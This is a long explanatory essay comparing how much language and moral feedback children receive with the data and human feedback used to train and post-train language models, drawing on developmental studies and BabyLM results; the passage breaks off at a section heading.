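# Can values be learned from child-scale amounts of human feedback?

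## What does the question ask, and what has to be counted?

Values are the standards by which a learner judges and chooses actions. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire whatever values they have in two steps. A model first learns to predict an enormous body of text. Its developers then adjust it using judgements of its answers made by people and, increasingly, by other models. Children acquire values from a small fraction of that much language and a few years of praise and scolding. Human feedback is expensive and the people who give it differ in reliability, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so it matters to developers whether an AI system could learn values from about as much feedback as a child receives.

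According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies have found that preschoolers are developing a capacity for genuine moral judgement. Three-year-olds say hitting is wrong even when teachers or parents allow it and no rule forbids it, and they give reasons like "because it hurts". It is hard to identify the lessons that taught them this. Children also learn from far fewer words than language models do. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts children's early exposure at roughly 10 to 100 million words, compared with one to ten trillion for many current models. Researchers call this difference the data gap.

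Both the children's achievement and the models' need for data are easy to overstate. *No Fair!* reports that about 70 per cent of four-year-olds said a moral violation would not be okay even if the teacher allowed it, which fits the older research. But 64 per cent said the same about breaches of convention, and the difference was not statistically reliable. So some of these children may treat rules in general as fixed, without seeing anything special about harm. Models train on trillions of words, but those words also teach grammar, geography and programming, so the total doesn't show how many a model needs to learn that people disapprove of hitting. Children and models are also tested differently, which makes them harder to compare. The psychologist Michael Frank points out in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that children usually get simple tasks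 with plenty of help, while models often get complex reasoning problems.

### Knowing, judging and acting

A girl can learn that hitting is wrong in three senses. She may know that people disapprove of it, and answer correctly when asked what her teacher thinks of hitting. She may be able to judge cases nobody has taught her, such as whether it is all right to thump a choking friend on the back. And she may refrain from hitting her little brother when he grabs her toy and no adult is in the room. A language model can likewise state that people condemn violence, judge an unfamiliar case correctly, or follow the standard during a long task when nobody is reading each step.

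Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, compared how much children think they should share with how much they do share. They gave 102 children aged three to eight four scented stickers each. Some of the children could give stickers to another child who would visit later, while a separate group only said how many they ought to give. Among the three- and four-year-olds, those who were only asked said they ought to give 1.76 stickers on average, close to half, while those who could give stickers away gave 0.50. The children who could give stickers away were afterwards asked what another child in their place should do. Seventy per cent of the youngest had given less than the amount they named, compared with 24 per cent of the seven- and eight-year-olds.

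The youngest group of givers had only about ten children, and the experimenter was watching, so the study did not test how children behave unobserved. In a follow-up, other three- and four-year-olds predicted how many stickers they would give. Their average was 0.94, again well short of half. Children of this age seem to know the norm and to know that they won't follow it, so a last-minute failure of willpower is an unlikely explanation for giving less than half.

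Hitting shows a similar pattern earlier in life. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* found that infants complied at once in 59 per cent of the situations where they were harming someone and their mother intervened. That was a higher rate than for other prohibitions, but infants still often defied their mother while she was right there.

A child may obey for the wrong reason. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* separates willing compliance from coerced compliance, where the child wants a reward or fears a punishment, but acknowledges that observers can find the two hard to tell apart. Psychologists call it internalisation when a rule that others first enforced comes to guide behaviour even when nobody is watching. One way to measure this is to ask mothers, as in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control,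 and the internalization of rules*, where they rated statements such as "Rarely repeats previously prohibited behavior even if adult is not present" on a seven-point scale. However, mothers may not see how their children behave when no adult is present.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement (reacting well or badly to what others do) and commentary (saying what people ought to do). On her account, small children comply and enforce first, through the same learning from rewards and familiarity that many animals have, and only later learn to talk and reason about rules. The children in the sticker study could say what they ought to do but did not do it. Success at one of the three is therefore weak evidence of success at another, for a child or a model.

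### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After enough of this, the model can plausibly continue a court judgment or a playground quarrel, but the procedure doesn't reward it for behaving well.

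Post-training is the name for everything after that. Its classic form comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT. They began with demonstrations: contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the pretrained model learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. A judgement of which of two outputs is better is a preference comparison, and the researchers used these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers as the contractors would. Reward models usually rest on a simple formula:

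P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is an answer's score. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by two points should be chosen about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no new human labels, so a limited number of human judgements can shape a great deal of training, but so can any errors in the reward model. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors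 and researchers, rather than to "human values" in any broader sense.

Developers have since varied this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a recent family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their training still goes from pretraining through demonstrations and preferences to reinforcement learning. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The reinforcement learning stage relies heavily on verifiable rewards, where a fixed rule replaces the reward model, for instance by checking whether a sum is correct. Such rules are much less help with values, since there is no comparable check for whether an answer was kind.

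Many developers also use AI feedback, in which another model does the judging, often by principles that people wrote. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 aims for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution. The line between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. Olmo 3 goes through "midtraining" between the two, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into this stage to prepare the model for post-training. Some of what looks like plain text prediction therefore already teaches the model how to respond to people.

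### Inductive bias

Suppose a three-year-old girl has twice knocked down her brother's tower of bricks, and both times her father said no. She could learn the rule "don't knock down other people's towers" or the rule "make sure other people's towers stay up", since both fit what happened. The rules differ only in cases like the dog being about to bump into the tower, when the second rule requires her to stop the dog and the first doesn't. Her father could scold her for knocking down towers another fifty times without helping her choose between the rules, because both forbid what she did each time.

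A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Every learner that goes beyond its examples has one, but it need not be inborn. Heyes cites work by Shaun Nichols and colleagues on this contrast between rules about acts and rules about consequences. People tend to read rules as being about acts, and the Nichols group showed that this tendency could come from general-purpose learning, though their account assumes that children start out with concepts such as agent, intention and cause.

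Models also have inductive biases. Some come from the architecture and the training algorithm. Pretraining adds many more before post-training begins, because the model learns from a huge number of examples of people extending a rule to a new case. It therefore makes sense to ask whether pretraining can substitute for whatever children bring to the task.

### What to count, and in which units

At breakfast, the girl's parents discuss the shopping, which is language but carries almost no information about right and wrong. Her mother then remarks that the neighbour has parked selfishly. This is normative input, which is information about what is right, wrong, allowed or expected, even though nobody meant it for the girl. When she hits her brother and her father says "no", that is a feedback event, which is a person responding to something the learner did. If she is eating quietly while her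 father tells her brother off for pulling the cat's tail, she receives normative input but no feedback, because nobody is responding to anything she did.

Total exposure, normative input and feedback events are different quantities, but people comparing children with machines often confuse them. Most often, they compare a child's few corrections with a model's trillions of words. The corrections should be compared with the human judgements used in post-training, and the trillions of words with everything the child has heard, whether or not it concerns values. A model's pretraining text also contains normative input, scattered through advice columns, novels and court rulings.

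Some normative input is nonverbal, so a count of words would miss it. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* describes an experiment in which three-year-olds watched someone perform an arbitrary action with an unfamiliar object. When another person did something different with the same object, the children protested. They had inferred a norm from a single demonstration, without any feedback on their own actions.

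The units differ too. Developers measure text in tokens, which include punctuation and parts of words, so their totals do not exactly match the number of words a child hears. Children also don't learn the same amount from every word. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed the vocabularies of 1,841 young children and found that they learned more from each further unit of language than from the one before. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo. Whether children also learn more from a correction at four than at two is a separate question.

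Feedback events can be counted, but the amount of information in each varies enormously. Information is naturally measured in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit and a choice among eight at most three. When a contractor ranks four answers from best to worst, that counts as one event, or as six preference comparisons if each pair is counted. The ranking conveys at most 4.6 bits, because four answers can be ordered in 24 ways.

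The true figure is usually lower. If one answer was 99 per cent certain to win, the verdict conveys about 0.08 of a bit on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same statistical argument, that comparisons with nearly certain outcomes add little to the reward model. A "no" that the child expected is just as uninformative, while "no, look, she's crying" gives a reason that could apply to many other cases.

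Twenty bits of feedback are enough to single out one candidate in a million, provided the learner already has the million candidates and each question halves the remaining candidates. So the amount of feedback a learner needs depends heavily on what it has before the feedback starts.

### Why children might need so little

One explanation is that children start with the right biases. In linguistics, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that children end up knowing more about their language than their experience could have taught them, so something must already narrow the range of grammars they consider. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) defends this argument against the suggestion that language models have refuted it. Frank's 2023 article mentions a broader version, in which infants start with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events. To extend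 the argument from grammar to norms, one would have to show that children know more about norms than they could have learned from the information around them. Heyes complains that researchers who think norm psychology is innate have mostly not tried to show this.

A framework from the psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), attributes children's speed more to learning actively, with all their senses and with other people, than to how much input they receive. The framework synthesises existing evidence, so it cannot by itself isolate the cause. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) comes closer to a test because it varied the data that models learned from. The natural ordering of speech to children gave the models no special advantage. The paper infers that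 something other than the words themselves, perhaps children's interaction with their input, makes children efficient learners. This argument works by elimination, and it does not rule out inborn biases.

The remaining possibility is that a casual count misses most of the input children get. Heyes calls this the wealth of the stimulus. Adults "leak" their attitudes in emotional reactions and stray remarks about other people, and children learn about sharing and helping through play as well as through teaching. This doesn't rule out the other explanations, and *Baby Scale* (2026) expects the data gap in language to have many causes. But if the hidden input is large, children use more guidance about right and wrong than they seem to. Heyes claims only that a child's surroundings may contain enough information, and the evidence is largely anecdotal and ethnographic, so the argument depends on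 someone counting the input children actually get.

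## How much more language do models need than children?

For decades, researchers have counted the words children hear, mostly to explain why some children learn to talk faster than others. The same counts show how much less language children hear than language models are trained on.

### The words children hear

The best-known count of the words children hear comes from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who visited 42 Kansas families for an hour a month, from before the child could talk until the child turned three. They transcribed the recordings and counted how often parents praised or forbade something. In *The Early Catastrophe* (2003), they report that the average child heard 616 words an hour in families on welfare, 1,251 in working-class families and 2,153 in professional families. Assuming about 100 waking hours a week, they estimated that these children would hear 13, 26 and 45 million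 words by the age of four.

The difference between the top and bottom figures became famous as the "30-million-word gap" between rich and poor children. But the bottom figure comes from only six families, all on welfare. The multiplication also assumes that an hour with a researcher in the room is like any other hour.

Douglas Sperry and colleagues later studied 42 other children in five American communities and found almost no class difference in how much the main caregiver spoke to the child, as Bower reports in *Huge ‘word gap’ holding back low-income children may not exist after all*. In poor black families in Alabama, main caregivers spoke 1,838 words an hour to their children, three times as many as in Hart and Risley's welfare families. Children there also overheard 3,203 words an hour, more than in any of the other communities, perhaps because they had more older siblings. By Hart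 and Risley's calculation, 3,203 words an hour adds up to 67 million words by the age of four.

Researchers dispute whether overheard words should count. Roberta Golinkoff and colleagues replied that Sperry's team had left out professional families, and that hearing adults discuss death and taxes can't teach language as well as a conversation about things that matter to the child. Sperry answered that young children are very interested when relatives talk about them. Overheard speech may matter even more for learning values than for learning vocabulary, because talk about other people can convey norms.

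*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem of short visits by pooling more than 40,000 hours of audio from small recorders that children aged two months to four years wore all day, in 12 countries. Children who heard more adult talk also talked more, though the study can't show which caused which. The amount of adult talk did not vary measurably with the mother's education or the child's age. The software counted bursts of adult speech rather than words, so the study doesn't provide a word total. The software also could not separate speech to the child from speech nearby.

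Separating speech addressed to children from all the speech around them helps with the dispute over class. Bergelson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which families' socioeconomic status correlated at 0.34 with the amount of speech addressed to infants, but at only 0.09 with the amount of all speech around them. So better-off parents may well say more to their children, while children in poorer homes hear nearly as much speech in total.

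Rough bounds are enough for a comparison with machines. Frank's 2023 article used a low figure of 100,000 words a month and a high figure of a million, or 6 to 60 million words by the age of five. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years might reach 400 million. In 2026 Frank used transcripts from both Hart and Risley's and Sperry's studies to add a middle estimate of 1,537 words an hour, or about 561,000 a month if a child is awake and listening for 12 hours a day. That is 34 million words by the age of five, with a range of 20 to 58 million for children within one standard deviation of the average.

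### The size of the gap

*Baby Scale* also gives a range of one to ten trillion words for the training sets of modern models. That is 30,000 to 300,000 times as many words as Frank's average five-year-old has heard. At 561,000 words a month, a child would need about 150,000 years to hear one trillion words.

Frank's 2023 article estimated that language models receive between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as children. But it used older models, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which were trained on half a trillion and one trillion tokens. A model trained on ten trillion words receives more than a million times as many as a five-year-old who has heard very little language. Even a model at the bottom of the current range is trained on 2,500 times as many words as the keen adult reader has met. The dispute over Hart and Risley's figures concerns a factor of about five, so it hardly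 affects these comparisons.

But these ratios compare what children hear with what developers choose to use, and developers use so much text because more text keeps making models better. A model may need far less for any particular ability. To find out, researchers have to train a model on a child's amount of text and test what it can do.

### Training a model on a child's amount of text

Entrants in the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a corpus of conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and other dialogue, but entrants may use their own text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which received 32 models and was the first to limit repetition.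 A model in the larger track could process at most a billion words, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through its text.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the best of the models they reviewed scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore comes from the first 10 million words.

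The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists care about most. English speakers turn "The boy who is hungry can cook" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Can the boy who is hungry cook?" A learner using the simpler rule "move the first auxiliary verb" would say "Is the boy who hungry can cook?" Most questions that a small child hears fit both rules, so the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias. Bazin and colleagues found that models hardly beat guessing on question formation, whatever text they were trained on and however much of it, up to 100 million words. Most entries to the first BabyLM challenge also tended to generalize from the surface order of words rather than from grammatical structure. Children seem to process syntax much as adults do by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

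The comparison isn't entirely fair. Models only have to pick the correct sentence from a pair, while people can tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version. Models also go through their text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The BabyLM organisers have argued that people can revisit what they heard in memory, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar this way.

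The best results have come from changing the architecture or the training task. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence. The organisers used it as a baseline in 2025. In the 100-million-word track, its best version averaged 43.5 across the language tests and the tests of resemblance to human learners, compared with 36.6 for the best competition entry. In the 10-million-word track, however, a model made of several specialised modules reached 42.3, about five points above the best baseline.

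Several ideas that imitate childhood more directly have done less well. The most popular is curriculum learning, which gives the model simple text first and harder text later, but hand-designed orderings have brought no consistent improvement. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no entry that added images to the text beat the organisers' baselines. Speech to children has no clear advantage as training text either. GPT-2 models, which are small by today's standards, got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of conversations with children as from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia.

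Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and models learn language in different ways. They argue that if models learned as children do, more realistic input ought to make a difference. The inference is reasonable, but a transcript leaves out most of what is special about talking to a child, such as pointing at the dog while saying "dog". The result may therefore be due to the limits of transcripts as much as to how models learn.

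Grammar is also the easiest part of language for these models. Some of the 2025 entries were comparable to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but they fell short of both Llama and people on a set of tasks that test understanding. They also could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanisms for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the BabyLM limit. This matters for values because learning a norm from a handful of corrections requires some way of learning from few examples.

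### One family's speech

The BabyLM corpus is a mixture that no actual child has heard. *Baby Scale* describes models that learned from what particular children heard, using transcripts from head-mounted cameras that children aged six months to three years wore at home. Feng, Tan and Frank trained separate models on the speech of each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures of families and on all 20 together. They then gave the models four tests, leaving out any question that contained a word missing from the transcripts. These are the results for the larger of their two GPT-2 models:

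| Test | Average single family (142,000 tokens) | All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 55.2% | 67.1% | 50% |
| Similarity of word meanings (correlation with human ratings) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Whether a made-up kind of thing inherits its category's properties | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Everyday knowledge of the world | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50% |

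Given twenty times as much speech, the models improved by 12 points on grammar and a little on word meanings, but not at all on knowledge of the world. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may be too narrow to teach much about the wider world, and that books and outings might supply what is missing.

The table leaves open whether child-scale language can teach world knowledge, because 2.8 million tokens is only about five months of listening at Frank's average rate. The researchers also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of simple conversations between children and caregivers, written by GPT-4, and scores on all four tests rose steadily over that range. The artificial conversations may cover more topics than real ones. But the real transcripts stop at 2.8 million tokens and the artificial ones start at 10 million, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from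 content and how much from quantity.

Models that learned from similar amounts of speech in different homes could also differ by several points. Varied grammatical patterns and the amount of talk by the child were among the best predictors of these differences, but the researchers examined 175 features across only 25 sets of training data, so some of these links could easily be coincidence. The models' predictions of the age at which children learn particular words were no better than predictions based on how common each word is.

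### Accelerating returns

Children may need so much less language than models because they get better at learning from it over time. Frank's 2026 paper tests this idea by fitting a model of word learning to children's vocabularies and then measuring language models on the same scale.

The starting point is an accumulator. Imagine a bucket for every word. Each time the child hears "spoon", a drop falls into the spoon bucket, and when the bucket is full the child can say "spoon". Some words have bigger buckets than others. Frank turns this into a probability with the same S-shaped curve that reward models use:

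P(child says the word) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. Ability grows with age:

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log H

In this formula, t is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently the child learns to begin with, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank holds constant. The important term is κ (kappa), which sets how quickly evidence builds up. The formula makes a child's total evidence proportional to t^κ. If κ is 1, a two-year-old has twice as much evidence as a one-year-old, as one would expect if every hour of listening counted equally. If κ is more than 1, later hours add more evidence than earlier ones.

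Suppose a one-year-old has one chance in a thousand of saying a certain word. If κ is 1, the chance rises to two in a thousand by age two. If κ is 11, the evidence grows by a factor of 2^11, or about 2,000, over the same year, and the chance rises to about two in three.

Frank estimated κ from checklists on which parents had marked the words their child could say. The 1,841 children were between eight months and three years old and were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and each had at least three checklists from different ages. κ came out between 10.6 and 13.3 across the five datasets. A version of the model with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse. It implied that children would learn some of the words only at the age of 21, though they actually learn them by three. For 371 Norwegian children, Frank also predicted each child's next checklist from the earlier ones. With five earlier checklists,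 allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92 per cent of the children.

Frank trained 180 GPT-2 models on transcripts of conversations with children. He used 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million, which is roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how well each model predicted about 600 common words, then calculated how steeply performance on each word rose with the amount of text. This slope is in the same units as κ, and it was close to 1. When he estimated the children's slopes word by word in the same way, they were still far above 1.

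The language models had constant returns. Some of a model's prediction error is unavoidable, because nobody can know exactly what a person will say next. The rest shrinks as the model gets more text. In Frank's models it shrank in proportion to D^−0.32, where D is the number of tokens, so each doubling of the text removed about 20 per cent of the remaining avoidable error, whether from one million tokens to two million or from 12 million to 24 million. For children, the proportional gain kept rising. Frank offers these "accelerating returns" as a possible explanation of the data gap.

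It is still only a candidate. The formula uses the child's age in place of the number of words heard, which is reasonable because children seem to hear speech at about the same rate between eight months and three years. But κ then includes everything else that changes with age. Frank mentions that memory and processing speed improve a great deal in these years, while a GPT-2 model's architecture doesn't change during training. He also suggests that children learn how to learn, for example by using the words they know to work out the ones they don't. His data can't separate the effects of brain maturation from those of learning to learn. Developers could try to reproduce learning to learn through training, but brain maturation would be harder to copy.

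The measurements also have weaknesses. Parents reported which words their children said, so a toddler who simply became more talkative would seem to have learned faster. The language models were instead scored on how well they predicted words in context. Frank compared how well different formulas fitted existing records, and nobody experimentally changed what the children heard. The language models were also small, and it is unclear whether much larger ones, which can learn from examples in a prompt, would also show constant returns when given new words.

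### Why a language gap need not be a gap in values

Models evidently need very different amounts of text to learn different parts of language. They get most of the way to human scores on ordinary grammar with 10 million words, remain near chance on question formation at 100 million, and learn nothing measurable about the world from 2.8 million tokens of family talk. A single ratio of how much language models and children need hides these differences, and values could fall anywhere in the range.

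Hardly anyone has tested whether models trained on child-scale amounts of language learn moral judgement. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests for the 2026 BabyLM challenge, which cover grammar, everyday knowledge, reading comprehension, keeping track of objects and resemblance to human readers and word learners, but not moral judgement. The nearest evidence concerns the norms of conversation, such as being truthful and relevant. Charpentier and colleagues describe a 2025 BabyLM workshop paper in which Askari and colleagues found that models became more sensitive to breaches of these norms with scale, but still fell well short of children after training on 100 million words.

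A model trained on only as much text as a child encounters would probably do badly on a moral test too, but perhaps mainly because it knows too little about the world. To see that it is wrong to pour bleach into someone's cup, a learner has to know that people drink from cups and that bleach is poisonous. Children learn much of this by looking, touching and tasting, which a word count doesn't include, while a text-only model has to learn it all from words. Much of the extra text that models need could therefore go toward learning about the world, and a model that already has this knowledge may need very little more data to learn which actions people condemn.

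A model can also learn to produce hate speech from 100 million words of text, though that is much easier than understanding what is wrong with it. Choshen and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on the BabyLM corpus could do this, and that the corpus contained a higher share of toxic and hateful sentences than the corpora used for some larger models. The organisers released a cleaned version for 2026.

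Finally, word counts don't measure how much correction a learner needs. A model might need 100,000 times as many words as a child to learn what bleach does, but then need either no more corrections than a child or many more to learn not to suggest drinking it.

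## How much guidance about right and wrong does a child receive?

Researchers have counted corrections far less often than words. In *Raising Toddlers*, Isarowong (2016) found surprisingly few earlier counts of how often parents guide toddlers' everyday behaviour. Most came from asking parents, which gives different results from watching them. In one survey Isarowong reviewed, parents listed the rules they taught, and rules about how to treat other people ranked second out of eight kinds. In the home videos Isarowong analysed, such rules made up 6 per cent of what families tried to teach. Parents may well remember incidents such as a bite better than routine, repeated instructions such as "come here".

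### What observers counted

Hart and Risley, who reported the "word gap" after visiting 42 Kansas families, also counted the affirmatives (encouraging words) and prohibitions that children heard. The average child in a professional family heard 32 affirmatives and 5 prohibitions an hour. The figures were 12 and 7 in working-class families, and 5 and 11 in families on welfare. Encouragement therefore varied more than sixfold between groups, while prohibitions varied only about twofold.

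Isarowong points out that all six welfare families were African American, compared with one of the 13 professional families. The study therefore can't separate the effect of income from that of race or the habits of six particular homes. However, Minton, Kagan and Levine (1971), in *Maternal Control and Obedience in the Two-Year-Old*, saw a similar pattern among 90 white firstborn children, whose mothers were markedly more prohibitive if they had not been to college.

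Hart and Risley's hourly rates count praise for sharing a biscuit together with praise for eating it, and a "no" about hitting together with a "no" about the stairs. In *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, the psychologist Audun Dahl classified corrections by what they were about. An observer visited 26 families for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and visited most of them again at 19 and 24 months. The observer filmed the child from a distance and logged every time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticised what the child had done. If the reason was unclear, the observer phoned the mother afterwards to ask.

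The 72 visits produced 1,861 situations, or 10.3 an hour. In 56 per cent of them the child was causing inconvenience, for instance by spilling food, and in 38 per cent the child was endangering itself. Only 120 situations, or 6.4 per cent, involved harming someone else by hitting, biting or kicking. The victims were siblings in 43 per cent of these cases, parents in 40 per cent and pets in the rest. Mothers gave a reason in 41 per cent of all situations, and were about as likely to do so when the child caused inconvenience as when it harmed someone else. Two people independently coded a fifth of the visits and agreed closely on how to classify the situations.

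Isarowong studied a very different group, 17 low-income African American families in Chicago. A camera operator had filmed them at home between 1983 and 1986, and Isarowong used one hour of video from each family at each of ages one, two and three, or 51 hours in total. Isarowong counted "message events", in which an adult conveyed something about how to behave, stay safe or look after oneself. The videos contained 1,895 of these, or 37 an hour, and 114 (6.0 per cent) were about other people's safety or about fairness.

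The rate is much higher than Dahl's partly because the definition is much broader. Telling a toddler to say hello to the camera counted as a message about manners, and bending down to fix her shoes counted as one about self-care, though neither is a correction. The dissertation also reports no check by a second coder, so it is hard to know whether someone else would have found 1,895 events in the same videos or assigned them the same topics.

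The two studies counted different things, so we should not read much into the fact that both arrived at about 6 per cent. Dahl counted only physical harm and left out quarrels over property, which were another 3 per cent of situations. Isarowong included sharing and fairness, and by the age of three more than half of the messages about other people concerned fairness and rights rather than physical harm. The hourly rates are also further apart than the percentages, at 0.67 for Dahl and 2.2 for Isarowong. Moral guidance also comes irregularly. At each age, five or six of the 17 Chicago families went the whole hour without any.

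Other observations give roughly similar overall rates. In Bailey's *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, 15 mothers with children of about 14 months gave a command every two minutes on average. *Mothers’ Orientations to Infants’ Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions* (Dahl, 2014) reviews earlier observations of one-year-olds and reports 10 to 20 conflicts with caregivers an hour, depending on what the researchers counted as a conflict.

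### One episode or four corrections?

Hoffman (2000), in *From Discipline to Internalization*, uses a unit he calls the discipline encounter. It begins when a child's behaviour departs from what the parent wants and ends when the child complies, the parent gives up or something interrupts them. If a mother says "put it down" four times before her daughter puts down a vase, an observer could record four events, but Hoffman would count one encounter. He argues that children's guilt about harming others originates in these encounters, especially those in which the child has hurt somebody. He focuses on them rather than on affection, play or good example partly because they are so frequent.

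In Hoffman's own study of preschoolers, parents made two or three attempts per encounter on average, though one encounter took 17, and the children complied in more than 80 per cent of encounters. If toddlers are similar, Dahl's 10.3 situations an hour would contain 20 to 30 attempts, which is close to Bailey's rate of commands. Isarowong counted each command, reminder, explanation and act of physical guidance as a separate practice and found 12,681 practices, about seven for every message and 250 an hour.

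The episode, rather than the individual command, is the better unit for comparison with people's judgements of a language model's answers. The fourth "put it down" may finally get the girl to put the vase back on the shelf, but it gives her hardly any information that the first didn't.

### From an hour to four years

Hart and Risley's 100 waking hours a week come to 5,200 hours a year. Their own totals run from birth to the age of four, which is 20,800 hours. The other two studies observed no child younger than about one, so it makes more sense to start them at the first birthday, which leaves 15,600 hours. The rest is multiplication:

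| What observers counted | Events per hour | Waking hours | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and prohibitions, Kansas families on welfare | 16 | 20,800 | 330,000 |
| Praise and prohibitions, Kansas working-class families | 19 | 20,800 | 400,000 |
| Praise and prohibitions, Kansas professional families | 37 | 20,800 | 770,000 |
| Mothers' interventions, Dahl's families | 10.3 | 15,600 | 160,000 |
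| Interventions about harming others, Dahl's families | 0.67 | 15,600 | 10,000 |
| Messages of all kinds, Chicago families | 37 | 15,600 | 580,000 |
| Messages about others' safety and fairness, Chicago families | 2.2 | 15,600 | 35,000 |

A child therefore receives hundreds of thousands of reactions and instructions about behaviour by the age of four. Perhaps 10,000 to 35,000 of them are about harm or fairness, or between 10 and 32 a day over three years. If mothers give a reason in 41 per cent of the cases involving harm, Dahl's lower figure implies about 4,300 explained cases. When mothers did explain, 63 per cent of their explanations mentioned the harm to the other person. At that rate, a mother says something like "that'll hurt your sister" roughly 2,700 times, or two or three times a day.

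The Kansas totals are probably too high for the first year. Hart and Risley began visiting when children were seven to nine months old, but their calculation applies the same rates back to birth. According to *Is It Time for “Time-In”?*, parents respond to misbehaviour increasingly often over the first year, and more often still in toddlerhood. Leaving out the first year lowers the Kansas range to between 250,000 and 580,000.

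Prohibitions are the easiest part to cross-check. Hart and Risley's 5 to 11 an hour is similar to Dahl's 10.3 interventions an hour, even though the studies took place decades apart. The match is imperfect because most of Dahl's parents had degrees, and the professional parents in Hart and Risley's Kansas study issued only 5 prohibitions an hour. Some of that difference could be because Dahl also counted physically holding a child back and distracting a child with a toy.

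The figures for harm and fairness are much less reliable. Both ends of that range are based on a total of 234 events in 43 families, so a few unusually rough toddlers could have shifted either end.

### Why the totals could be too high

Dahl scheduled every visit to include a mealtime, when toddlers drop things and parents are watching them. Every child also had an older sibling under eight in the room. Siblings were the victims in 43 per cent of the cases of harm, so an only child might get closer to 6,000 corrections for hurting others than 10,000, unless the child hurt parents or pets more often instead. If the child was not interacting with anyone in the first hour selected, Isarowong chose a later one. This excludes quiet periods that should lower the average.

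A hundred waking hours a week is also a lot for a toddler, since it means more than 14 hours a day. If children are awake for 12 hours a day, as Frank assumed when calculating how many words they hear, every total falls by about 16 per cent.

The totals also include months that nobody observed. Dahl's visits stopped at age two and Isarowong's videos at three, so the totals apply the toddler rate of correction to three-year-olds. In Chicago the overall rate barely changed with age, with 633 messages at one, 629 at two and 633 at three. But four-year-olds spend more time with other children and may need fewer reminders about the stairs, and the videos can't show whether these changes cancel out.

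### Why they could be too low

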